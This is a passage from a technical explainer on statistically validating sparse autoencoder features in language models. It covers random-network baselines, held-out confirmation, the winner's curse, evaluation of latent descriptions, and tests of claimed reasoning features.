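Using the outcomes of a random 20% of the people, they picked the variant with the strongest association in each group as its representative. This would normally invalidate the later test. To avoid this, they made the copies identical to the originals for those people, so that their data could still improve the fitted model without favouring any variant over its copy.

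The same approach could work for latents grouped by the correlation of their activations. The groups should be fixed without using the labels, and the report should list every member of each group, since the representative may not be the latent that the network uses. A low correlation cut-off gives large groups that are easy to detect but hard to describe, while a high cut-off gives more specific groups, but the knockoffs may again be too similar to their originals. Candès and colleagues also suggest extending knockoffs to test whole groups without representatives.

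## Comparing with random networks and random dictionaries

Knockoffs and p-values can show that a latent carries information about a label, but not that training put it there. A random direction can also carry information about the label. Suppose that a layer with 2,304 dimensions represents positive and negative reviews as two clouds of points, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 5 apart. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to the line between the centres has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, so it separates the classes with a Cohen's d of about 0.44. On 2,000 reviews, its t statistic would be about 10, which easily passes a Bonferroni correction. The association is real and would hold on new reviews.

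A random baseline repeats the whole search on a network or an autoencoder that lacks some of the training. If the repeated search produces latents that look equally good, the finding does not depend on the missing training.

### Which part to randomise

Each baseline removes something different, so each one challenges a different claim.

| Baseline | What it keeps | Claim it challenges |
|---|---|---|
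| Shuffled labels | The trained network and dictionary | The latent is associated with the label |
| Network at random initialisation | The architecture and the text | The network learned the feature in training |
| Network with shuffled or redrawn weights | Also the typical size of the trained weights | The same claim, with less risk that weight size explains the difference |
| The same, but with the trained token embeddings | Also what training taught the network about single tokens | The later layers compute the feature |
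| Autoencoder with a frozen random decoder | The trained network; the encoder still learns | A good score shows that the decoder directions are right |
| Autoencoder with a frozen random encoder | The trained network; the decoder still learns | A good score shows that the autoencoder learned when each latent should be active |

(Token embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. Shuffling weights means rearranging the numbers within each weight matrix.)

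A baseline is informative only if it removes the property being claimed. One option that takes little compute is to rotate all the activations at random. Rotation preserves every distance and angle, so an ordinary linear probe works as well afterwards as before. This baseline can therefore test the claim that a particular neuron represents sentiment, but not the claim that some direction does.

### Descriptions of latents in random transformers

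Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of these models: one with the weights at initialisation, one with weights redrawn using the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and one with redrawn weights but the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

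A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each of 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the description to judge whether the latent was active on the tokens marked in a passage. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. This overlap is not universal. The random versions of smaller models had relatively low scores, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on one-layer models in which description scores separated trained from random networks.

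The example latents help explain it. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent was active on "trainers" and another on "Fest", as in "Comic Fest". A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe and needs no learned computation. The trained model also had single-word latents, including one for "Security".

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens,

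$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation, in its strongest passages, that falls on token $v$. The entropy is 0 for a latent active on one token and about 2.3 for a latent divided equally among ten. In trained networks the average rose with depth, while in random networks it stayed low. The two measures together were more informative than either alone. In the random versions of the largest model, latents active on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions, but the trained version also had latents that were active on many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. For someone judging a selected latent, that combination is much better evidence of learning than a high description score on one word.

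### Why random networks have readable latents

A random layer scrambles its input without necessarily destroying the input's structure. Suppose that the embedding of a token is a sparse combination of directions, $x=Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

The same sparse $z$ now gives the coefficients for a new set of directions, the columns of $WD$, and we can train an autoencoder to find those instead. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, random two-layer networks seemed to preserve sparse structure and sometimes to increase it. They do not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

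Stability across seeds seems to distinguish trained networks from random ones better than description scores do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders with the same settings on an ordinary GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised one. In the trained network, a large share of latents had a high reappearance probability over a wide range of matching cut-offs. In the random network, that share was much smaller and most latents were unstable, yet some autoencoders still had high description scores.

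The instability of latents for single words is puzzling, since the words are the same in every run. One possible reason is that the dictionary is smaller than the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and these autoencoders typically had 16,384 latents, so there may be many equally good ways to divide the tokens among the latents, and each seed may produce a different one. If so, a larger dictionary might be more stable even on a random network. The result comes from one small model, and it would be worth repeating at other dictionary sizes before treating stability as a general test for learning.

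### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. They doubted the usual scores because, in the test on artificial activations described earlier, all four architectures missed most of the 3,200 known directions despite good reconstruction. Some of those directions were very rarely active. In an easier version, where every direction was active on 0.625% of examples, TopK recovered 99.9% of them instead of 43%, but the other three architectures still recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent, although the autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance. Rarity therefore explains most of TopK's failures but not those of the other architectures.

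Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three handicapped versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

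They trained each version on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table gives average results over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 latents active per token. Where they tried two ways of drawing the random directions, the table gives results for the one they used in their main comparison.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
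|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that distinguishes two classes using only the latents whose mean activation differs most between them. With two classes, guessing would score 0.5. The editing test transfers latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris.

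Korznikov and colleagues also scored descriptions of 200 randomly chosen latents from each version. The fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and the best baseline averaged 0.87, while guessing would again score 0.5. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

Their summary compares baseline scores with those of the trained autoencoder, giving 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the baseline scores come from different versions, and no single version matched the trained autoencoder on everything. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 in probing but only 0.55 in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 in editing but only 0.66 in probing.

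Significance tests across all three layers gave similarly mixed results. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. In editing, none of the 6 comparisons with a soft-frozen decoder was significant, compared with 20 of the other 24. With three seeds per version, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence of equality. Some of the significant differences are also uninformative, since one frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 in probing.

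### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder came closest to the trained one overall, so the argument depends on how much the soft-frozen decoder could learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any latent starts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This baseline therefore has practically no chance of representing that direction exactly.

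A latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction can still turn by about 37 degrees, enough to get fairly close to a target direction. In 2,304 dimensions, the nearest of 73,728 random starting directions is typically about 85 degrees from a given target. Turning that latent 37 degrees towards the target raises the cosine between them to about 0.67, just short of the usual cut-off of 0.7 for matching latents, so the resulting dictionary is hardly random.

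A tighter limit gives a better test. By the same calculation, a minimum cosine of 0.95 allows a cosine of only about 0.39 with the target. Under this limit, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the scores are insensitive to the decoder directions.

Both decoder baselines still trained the encoder, which determines when a latent is active. Probing and description scores depend on this, so the baselines' high scores are less surprising. If a frozen decoder scores equally well, that barely weakens the claim that a latent detects sentiment, but claiming that the decoder direction is the network's own representation of sentiment requires other evidence. The frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison for detection, and it did clearly worse on descriptions.

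Frozen TopK autoencoders were also competitive on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's better recovery of artificial directions does not carry over to real activations. That goes too far, because if trained and frozen dictionaries score similarly, we cannot tell from the scores how many true directions either of them found.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., revised November 2026) treats random baselines as part of a more general argument. It says that an explanation of a network is an estimate computed from limited data, like an average or a regression coefficient, and should therefore be reported with its uncertainty and tested against specific alternatives.

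They define the quality of an explanation $e$ by its expected error over a set of questions about the network,

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[D\big(a(q),\hat a_e(q)\big)\big],$$

where $a(q)$ is the network's actual answer to question $q$, $\hat a_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. A question might be what the output is on a certain input, or what it becomes when someone sets a unit to 1. The researcher has to choose the questions, the explanations to consider and the measure of error. After that, finding the best explanation is an ordinary problem of estimation.

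A network's output may have no unique explanation. In one of their examples, two units each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who only observes the network could explain the output by the first unit, the second unit or both, and all three explanations predict it perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't leave only one, because the two one-unit explanations are equally simple. But setting the first unit to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which contradicts the explanation that uses only the second unit. Setting the second unit to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only the first.

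A random baseline would not have solved this problem, because all three explanations would beat it. Beating the baseline shows only that a finding depends on training, so choosing among explanations that all beat it requires further tests, usually interventions.

Méloux and colleagues anticipate the objection that better methods will make such statistics unnecessary. They respond that many of the improvements so far, including random baselines, are statistical remedies. They argue that engineers who judge explanations by their usefulness also need these statistics, because a test of usefulness can give good scores to something meaningless. The editing results above are a fair example of this. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

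### What a matching baseline does not rule out

Random networks carry information about their input, so some of the structure researchers find in them is real. For example, a latent in an untrained network that is active on "Fest" does detect that word. If a trained network has the same kind of latent, the random baseline weakens the claim that training produced it, but not the claim that it detects the word.

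Méloux and colleagues make this distinction in their experiments with BERT, an older language model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech and compared them with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the tokens and survives random layers, so the relevant measure is how much the trained network adds. For sentiment in film reviews, every layer did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than the random copies, though the gap grew in later layers.

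The researcher's choice of which weights to randomise affects how much of a result they attribute to training. When probing Pythia-160M for the locations of places around the world, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so they preserved or added spatial information. The embeddings' 45% also came from training, but a comparison with this baseline doesn't attribute it to the later layers.

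Another objection is that a baseline matching a dictionary's average score doesn't show that every selected latent is empty. Suppose that 90% of the latents in a trained dictionary detect single words and have a description score of 0.85, while the other 10% represent abstract concepts and score 0.80. If every latent in the random dictionary detects a single word and scores 0.85, the random dictionary averages 0.85 and the trained one 0.845, even though the random dictionary has no abstract latents. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing beyond what random networks contain.

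Selected latents also differ from the random samples of 100 or 200 latents that produced these averages. It would be fairer to apply the same selection rule to the random network and compare the two lists. One can also compare each latent with its own controls. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), for example, uses random directions and controls matched on how often the latent is active.

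### From random runs to a p-value

The formula for shuffled labels also works for random networks. The researcher chooses one summary of the search, such as the highest score on the list, and computes it for the trained network and for $B$ random ones. If $c$ random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is $(1+c)/(B+1)$.

If none of 19 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. If one does, p is 2/20, or 0.10. As with shuffles, the number of runs limits how small the p-value can be, and runs can be slow. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each autoencoder.

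| Random runs | Smallest possible p-value | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 2.5 days |
| 19 | 0.05 | 9.5 days |
| 99 | 0.01 | 50 days |
| 999 | 0.001 | 500 days |

This comparison takes much less compute with smaller models and shorter training, and probes don't need an autoencoder. A researcher who has enough compute for only five runs should report all five scores.

Every random run has to repeat the complete procedure, including training the autoencoder, filtering and selection. If the researcher trained three dictionaries on the real network and kept the best, each random network also needs three. Reusing the trained network's dictionary on a random network's activations would make the comparison unfair, because that dictionary was never fitted to them.

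A small p-value shows that the trained network differs from the random ones on the chosen summary, but the difference may be trivial or have an uninteresting cause, such as larger weights. So the size of the difference matters as much as the p-value. In the test on place locations, the trained network's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline, but that figure is large partly because the random networks varied little.

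Testing thousands of latents separately this way is impractical, because it would take as many random networks as it took shuffles. It is more realistic to compare how many latents a rule selects in the trained network and in random ones. Suppose it selects 60 in the trained network and an average of 48 in the random ones. Training accounts for perhaps 12 of the 60, but the counts don't show which 12. If the researcher then also requires each latent to be active on many different tokens, and the counts fall to 20 and 2, the shorter list is much better evidence that the network learned something.

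## Confirming features and their descriptions on new data

A latent can pass a multiple-testing correction and beat a random baseline but still have an inflated score if the researcher measured it on the same documents used to select it. Its description can also seem more accurate than it is if the reader wrote and judged it using the same passages. Both the latent and its description need to be tested on data that wasn't used to choose them.

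### Why selected effects shrink

In the hypothetical search through 4,000 latents, 40 had a true Cohen's d of 0.15. With 2,000 documents, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.045, so the estimates for these 40 mostly fall between 0.06 and 0.24. Benjamini–Hochberg selected latents with an estimate above about 0.156, which is slightly more than the true value, so one of these 40 could be selected only if chance had raised its estimate.

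The 18 real latents that passed have an average estimated effect of about 0.19, which is a quarter too high. The two false ones average about 0.17, although their true effect is zero. On new documents, the average for the whole list should fall from 0.19 to about 0.135. Statisticians call this overestimation the winner's curse. It can occur even when the correction works, because the correction limits the number of false discoveries and not the error in the estimated effects.

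A stricter threshold increases the inflation. The six real latents that pass the Bonferroni threshold have an average estimate of about 0.22. With 8,000 documents, almost every real latent passes whether or not noise raised its estimate, so the inflation nearly disappears.

To confirm the list, the researcher fixes the 20 latents and the direction of each effect, then tests them on 2,000 new documents. The Bonferroni correction now covers only 20 tests, so the threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Each real latent has a 63% chance of passing, so about 11 of the 18 should pass. The chance that at least one of the two false latents passes is about 1 in 200.

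Someone who took the estimate of 0.19 at face value would expect about 16 confirmations and might conclude that several features had failed to replicate, when in fact the test had too little power. Confirming 90% of the real latents would take about 3,300 documents, but a calculation based on 0.19 would give about 2,050. A one-sided test is legitimate here because the first stage fixed the direction of the effect, and it would raise the expected number of confirmations from 11 to about 13.

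The researcher should report the new estimates for all 20 latents. Those that pass the second test will again have passed partly by luck, and their average estimate in the new data would be about 0.18.

### Dividing the data

A complete search uses data for four purposes:

| Part | Use | Problem if the researcher also confirms on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train the autoencoder | Some latents may fit quirks of these particular texts |
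| Selection | Filter, score and choose latents; set thresholds | The effects are too large |
| Description | Write descriptions and keep the best ones | Wording that suits only these passages looks accurate |
| Confirmation | Test the fixed latents and descriptions once | A second attempt after a failure is a new selection |

Overlap with the autoencoder's training text is usually the least harmful kind, because the autoencoder is trained without the labels. It becomes more serious if the researcher uses the labels to choose the dictionary's width or sparsity.

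A random split is not enough when documents are related. Suppose 200 of 4,000 prompts come from one template, all 200 have a positive label, and a latent responds to a phrase in the template. A random split puts about 100 of these prompts in each half, and the latent has a t statistic of about 10 in both. If the researcher instead keeps all prompts from a template in the same half, the latent fails confirmation, as it should. The same problem arises with several reviews by one critic, or copies of an article on different websites.

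The language model that writes the descriptions may also leak information about the test data. It was probably trained on well-known public data sets, including their labels, so text published after its training is a safer test.

When there are no new documents, splitting the existing ones makes real features harder to detect. Suppose the researcher has only 2,000 documents, picks the top 40 latents using half of them, and tests those 40 on the other half. About 15 of the 40 would be real. Bonferroni would confirm about three of these, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% about eight. Testing all 4,000 latents on all 2,000 documents found six with Bonferroni and 18 with Benjamini–Hochberg. Splitting therefore finds fewer features, but it gives effect sizes without the winner's curse and a fair test of the written descriptions, which a correction can't provide.

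### From latents to written hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a pipeline around such a split. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome:

1. Train a TopK autoencoder on text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text.
2. Fit a regression with an L1 penalty to predict the outcome, and adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents have nonzero weights.
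3. Show a language model ten texts that strongly activate a latent and ten that weakly activate it, and ask for a concept that separates them. Do this three times and keep the description that best predicts the latent's activity on 200 texts.
4. Ask a second language model whether each held-out text contains the concept. Fit one regression to the answers for all 20 concepts and count those with a p-value below 0.0025.

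The last step doesn't use the latents' activations, so it tests the written description directly. For the same reason, the findings are about texts and outcomes, not how a network works.

| Data | Outcome | Training | Validation | Held out | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of Upworthy headlines | Which one got more clicks | 8,800 | 1,000 | 4,400 | 15 of 20 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | Star rating | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15 of 20 |
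| Speeches in Congress, 2005–07 | Speaker's party | 114,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 15 of 20 |

In total, 45 of 60 hypotheses passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. When Movva and colleagues selected embedding dimensions instead of autoencoder features, 30 passed.

They also took steps to prevent leakage between the parts of the data. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so splitting by experiment alone would have put identical texts in different parts. They kept these duplicates together. They split long speeches into excerpts, kept all excerpts of a speech in the same part, and used only one excerpt per speech in the held-out data. They needed a separate held-out set because they had used the outcomes in the validation data to tune the autoencoder's width and sparsity.

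A theorem in the study shows how much a description can lose. Let $Z$ indicate whether the latent is active, $\hat Z$ whether the text contains the described concept, and $S$ the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the property, ignoring its sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(P(\hat Z=0),P(Z=0))}.$$

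Here precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent, and recall is the share of activating texts that contain the concept. Suppose a latent separates the outcomes by 0.30, precision and recall are both 0.9, and the latent and concept are each absent from 95% of texts. Then the description separates the outcomes by at least 0.19. If precision and recall are both 0.7 instead, the theorem does not guarantee that the description separates the outcomes at all.

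The selected descriptions had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84, which allows a loss of at least 0.16. All but one of the confirmed headline hypotheses had a separation of 0.16 or less. The theorem shows why accurate descriptions matter, but it can't replace the held-out test.

Some of the 15 hypotheses that failed may be true but redundant, because each hypothesis had to add information beyond the other 19. Some of the 45 that passed are very weak on their own. For example, speeches that discussed economic growth were only 0.01 more likely to come from a Republican. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the selection step to control for variables the researcher names, which would help with confounders such as length or topic.

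### New samples, new sources and new teams

Testing a result on held-out documents from the same collection shows whether it was due to chance in the first sample, but not whether it holds in other collections, because both samples share any peculiarities of the collection.

One confirmed hypothesis about Congress, for example, was that speeches containing "I ask unanimous consent" were 0.30 more likely to come from a Republican. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the majority party handles much of the routine business, so the phrase may indicate membership in the majority rather than in the Republican Party. More speeches from the same two years would confirm the hypothesis again, but testing whether it depends on which party is in the majority would require speeches from a Congress with a Democratic majority.

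For a sentiment latent, a new source might be product reviews, or film reviews from another site. If the latent fails there, the original finding could still be true. The latent may follow sentiment only in film reviews, in which case the researcher should narrow the claim.

Replication by an independent team provides a further check because the team writes its own code and chooses its own filters, prompts and thresholds. If the original team reuses a faulty script on new data, it will repeat the error. The most informative replication changes both the data source and the team, but if it fails, it may be hard to tell which change was responsible.

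### Scoring a description

A confirmed association leaves open whether the words attached to the latent are right. Researchers usually ask a language model to predict the latent's behaviour from the description alone. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four common scores:

- Simulation: the model predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
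- Detection: the model says which texts activate the latent.
- Fuzzing: the model sees texts with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the description.
- Purity: the model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, and the score is high if the strongest activations fall on texts that do.

Simulation is the oldest. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five cheaper scores, including detection and fuzzing.

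These tests often take their positive examples from the texts on which the latent is most active, which show only part of its behaviour. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 texts, of which the strongest 20 are about horror films and the other 980 are about anything frightening. A reader who sees only the strongest 20 describes the latent as "horror films", and this description gets a perfect score when tested on similar texts, even though it is wrong for most of the texts on which the latent is active.

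Descriptions can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a latent that a public database described as responding to web development instructions. Texts written from that description did not activate it, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another latent, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

A description can score well on one measure and poorly on another. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures whether texts written from a description activate the latent (clarity), whether activation is higher on natural texts that contain the concept (responsiveness), whether strong activations occur only on the concept (purity), and whether steering the latent produces the concept (faithfulness). A latent for the expression "under someone's belt" was described as "belt". Purity and responsiveness were high, but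 clarity was low because most sentences about belts don't activate the latent. In a Llama model, the 10% of descriptions with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

A better test samples the whole range of activations and includes difficult negatives. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses 20 positive texts for each latent, five from each of four activation bands between zero and the maximum. Its 20 negatives are ten texts on which the latent is inactive and ten near misses.

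Close negatives matter because even a vague description is enough to rule out unrelated text. For a latent that responds to reviews of horror films, the description "film reviews" scores almost perfectly when the negatives are recipes and computer code, but no better than chance when they are reviews of comedies. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose negative sentences that are similar to the positive ones, and find that this exposes biases in existing description methods, which tend to produce descriptions that are too broad.

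### When the score itself is unreliable

The winner's curse also applies to description scores. van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 latents in each of two models, then repeated the process with a new random draw of example texts. For simulation, detection and purity, the top 10 or 20 latents from the two draws overlapped about as much as random lists would. The average scores were fairly stable, so the problem was not visible from them.

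On Pythia-160M, lasting differences between latents accounted for only about 18% of the variation in detection scores. A latent that scored two standard deviations above average in one draw would therefore be expected to score only about 0.36 standard deviations above average in the next. Anyone who selects latents by their description scores should report the scores from a fresh draw.

The way a test is built can also reveal the correct answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of latents. The program that made the tests marked an average of 1.9 tokens in positive examples and 3.6 in negative ones. On 500 GPT-2 latents, a rule given the number of marks in the negative examples, but not the description, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used the descriptions.

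This doesn't show that the language models used the marks. When Chen removed the clue, the accuracy of the one language model tested stayed about the same. There is also no evidence that published rankings of latents are wrong. But an accuracy of 0.84 is hard to interpret when simple counting does better. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the description, and checking that a shuffled description does no better than that rule. On passages cut from natural text at random positions, one commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when the model was given the right description, and 0.013 when it was given another latent's.

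Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that a low score may reflect either a latent with no coherent pattern or a poor description of a coherent one. A new description can fix only the second problem. High scores are also ambiguous, since latents in random networks can get them too.

### Does the latent respond to similar new text?

Even an accurate account of the texts that activate a latent leaves out the texts that should activate it and don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, call the share of similar new texts on which a latent is active its sensitivity. They measure it without a description, so a badly worded one can't affect the result:

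1. Collect 15 passages that activate the latent, ten of them the strongest.
2. Ask a language model to write ten new passages like them.
3. Count how many of the new passages activate the latent.

In a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had a description score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages written by a language model, and 23 on at most a fifth. People compared new passages with the originals without knowing where each came from. They judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that activated it, so poor writing by the language model is not the main reason for the failures.

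Ten passages give only a rough estimate of a latent's sensitivity. If every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.8, we would expect about 44 of the 1,347 to score 0.5 or less by chance, so noise may account for some of the 82. It can't account for the 23, because we would expect fewer than one latent to score that low. The filters also removed 79% of the sampled latents, mainly because they were too rare or stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text. The results may differ for rare latents, which are often the ones researchers are looking for.

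In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases to study rarer latents in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2. Among rare latents active on the original text, the share still active on a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of active latents allowed per token rose from 32 to 128. When more latents are allowed, many are only just strong enough to be included, and a small change in wording can exclude them. Common latents were much more stable.

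Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in wider dictionaries, while Huang and colleagues found that width made little difference. One possible reason for the disagreement is that wider dictionaries contain more rare latents, which would lower an average over all latents but not an average over latents of similar frequency. The studies also tested very different widths, and Huang and colleagues went no higher than 12,288.

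Huang and colleagues also give a good example of splitting by source. They kept each text and its paraphrases together, and used separate texts for training, measuring frequency, choosing settings and evaluation. They then tested their proposed remedy on a further collection, where it raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points.

### Testing supposed reasoning features

Several teams had compared text in which a model reasons step by step with other text, and interpreted the latents with the largest differences as reasoning features. In the most thorough attempt to find flaws in a set of selected features, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*) tested whether such latents respond to reasoning or only to words like "wait" and "therefore".

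They took 1,000 passages of reasoning, either from worked mathematics problems or from general questions, and 1,000 passages of ordinary web text. They recorded each latent's maximum activation in each passage, ranked the latents by Cohen's d, and generally kept the top 100. They did this for 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning data or ranking score. In the 14 main configurations, the selected latents had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, which is a substantial difference.

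In the study, a latent counts as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions. It must respond reliably to reasoning and much less to other text, not respond to other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keep responding when a paraphrase changes the style but not the logic.

To test the second condition, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that most activated each latent and inserted a few into web text, for example three tokens in a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of doing this and counted the one with the largest effect. In the main configurations, 45–90% of the latents showed at least a small increase in activation (d ≥ 0.2). Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43–96%.

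"At least a small increase" covers very different results. For each model, the table combines results from all the layers and both kinds of reasoning text, but it excludes two configurations that used other ranking scores.

| Model | Latents tested | At least a small increase (d ≥ 0.2) | Large increase (d ≥ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 600 | 67% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 600 | 83% | 53% |
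| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 200 | 68% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 75% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 178 | 44% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 200 | 50% | 2% |

Inserted words explain few of the latents well in the two Gemma 2 models. A large increase in activation also doesn't always match the response to real reasoning. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, inserting words raised the mean activation almost to its level on reasoning text, but raised the median only about a third of the way.

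For latents that did not respond to inserted words, a language model tried to generate counterexamples. It proposed a pattern that the latent might detect, then wrote non-reasoning texts that fit the pattern and paraphrases of reasoning text that avoided it. A non-reasoning text counted as a success if it produced more than 50% of the latent's maximum activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. The model wrote five texts of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three successes of each kind.

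Ma and colleagues analysed 248 such latents in the main configurations and rejected all of them, 236 with high confidence. One responded to instructions for packing china because they mentioned wrapping plates "separately" and cups "individually". Another seemed to detect first-person plans but stopped responding when a paraphrase put the same content impersonally.

The selected latents also varied with the source of the reasoning. For the same model and layer, the top 100 latents from the mathematics problems and the top 100 from the general questions had only 11 to 32 in common. This overlap is far higher than chance, but low for latents that supposedly represent reasoning in general.

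### How much the reasoning study rules out

Taking the strongest of eight insertion methods makes the effects look larger, for the same reason that selecting latents does, but it probably adds few false positives. With 500 passages in each group, an increase of 0.2 is more than three standard errors, so a latent with no real response would have less than a 1% chance of reaching it in any of the eight attempts.

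A more serious problem is that the comparison text had nothing inserted. Adding any three words to the start of a passage makes it less natural and may change the activations. Adding three words to the start was also the most effective method for 70% of the latents in the configuration the study examined in detail. Inserting unrelated words in the same places would show how much of the increase comes from the specific words.

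The search for counterexamples is also a very strict test. A latent can fail because of three successful counterexamples among as many as 50 attempts of each kind, and a language model makes the final judgement. Some of the texts "without reasoning" are debatable. One describes how the writer will review a novel, first identifying the author's aims and then considering the themes, which many people would call reasoning. It would help to run the same procedure on some uncontroversial latents, such as one for French text, because if those failed too, the rejection of all 248 would tell us less.

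Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect latents that follow cue words. Suppose that a cue always lies along one direction with size 1, and that the rest of the reasoning has the same total size but varies over 100 other directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. An L1 penalty that subtracts 0.2 from the size of every coefficient, stopping at zero, leaves 0.8 of the cue but removes about 99% of the varied part's squared length. Sparsity could therefore favour cues, but the model assumes that the rest of the reasoning is spread out in this way. If a network represented some step of reasoning along a single stable direction, the same penalty would preserve it.

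The definition is also strict. A latent that responds to "wait" fails the second condition, but the model may use that word as a signal to recheck its work. The latent would then take part in reasoning without representing reasoning in general. Ma and colleagues accept that cues and reasoning can be linked, and that reasoning may be spread over many latents. Their results are strong evidence against calling a latent a reasoning feature just because it is more active on reasoning text, but much weaker evidence that the latent plays no part in reasoning.

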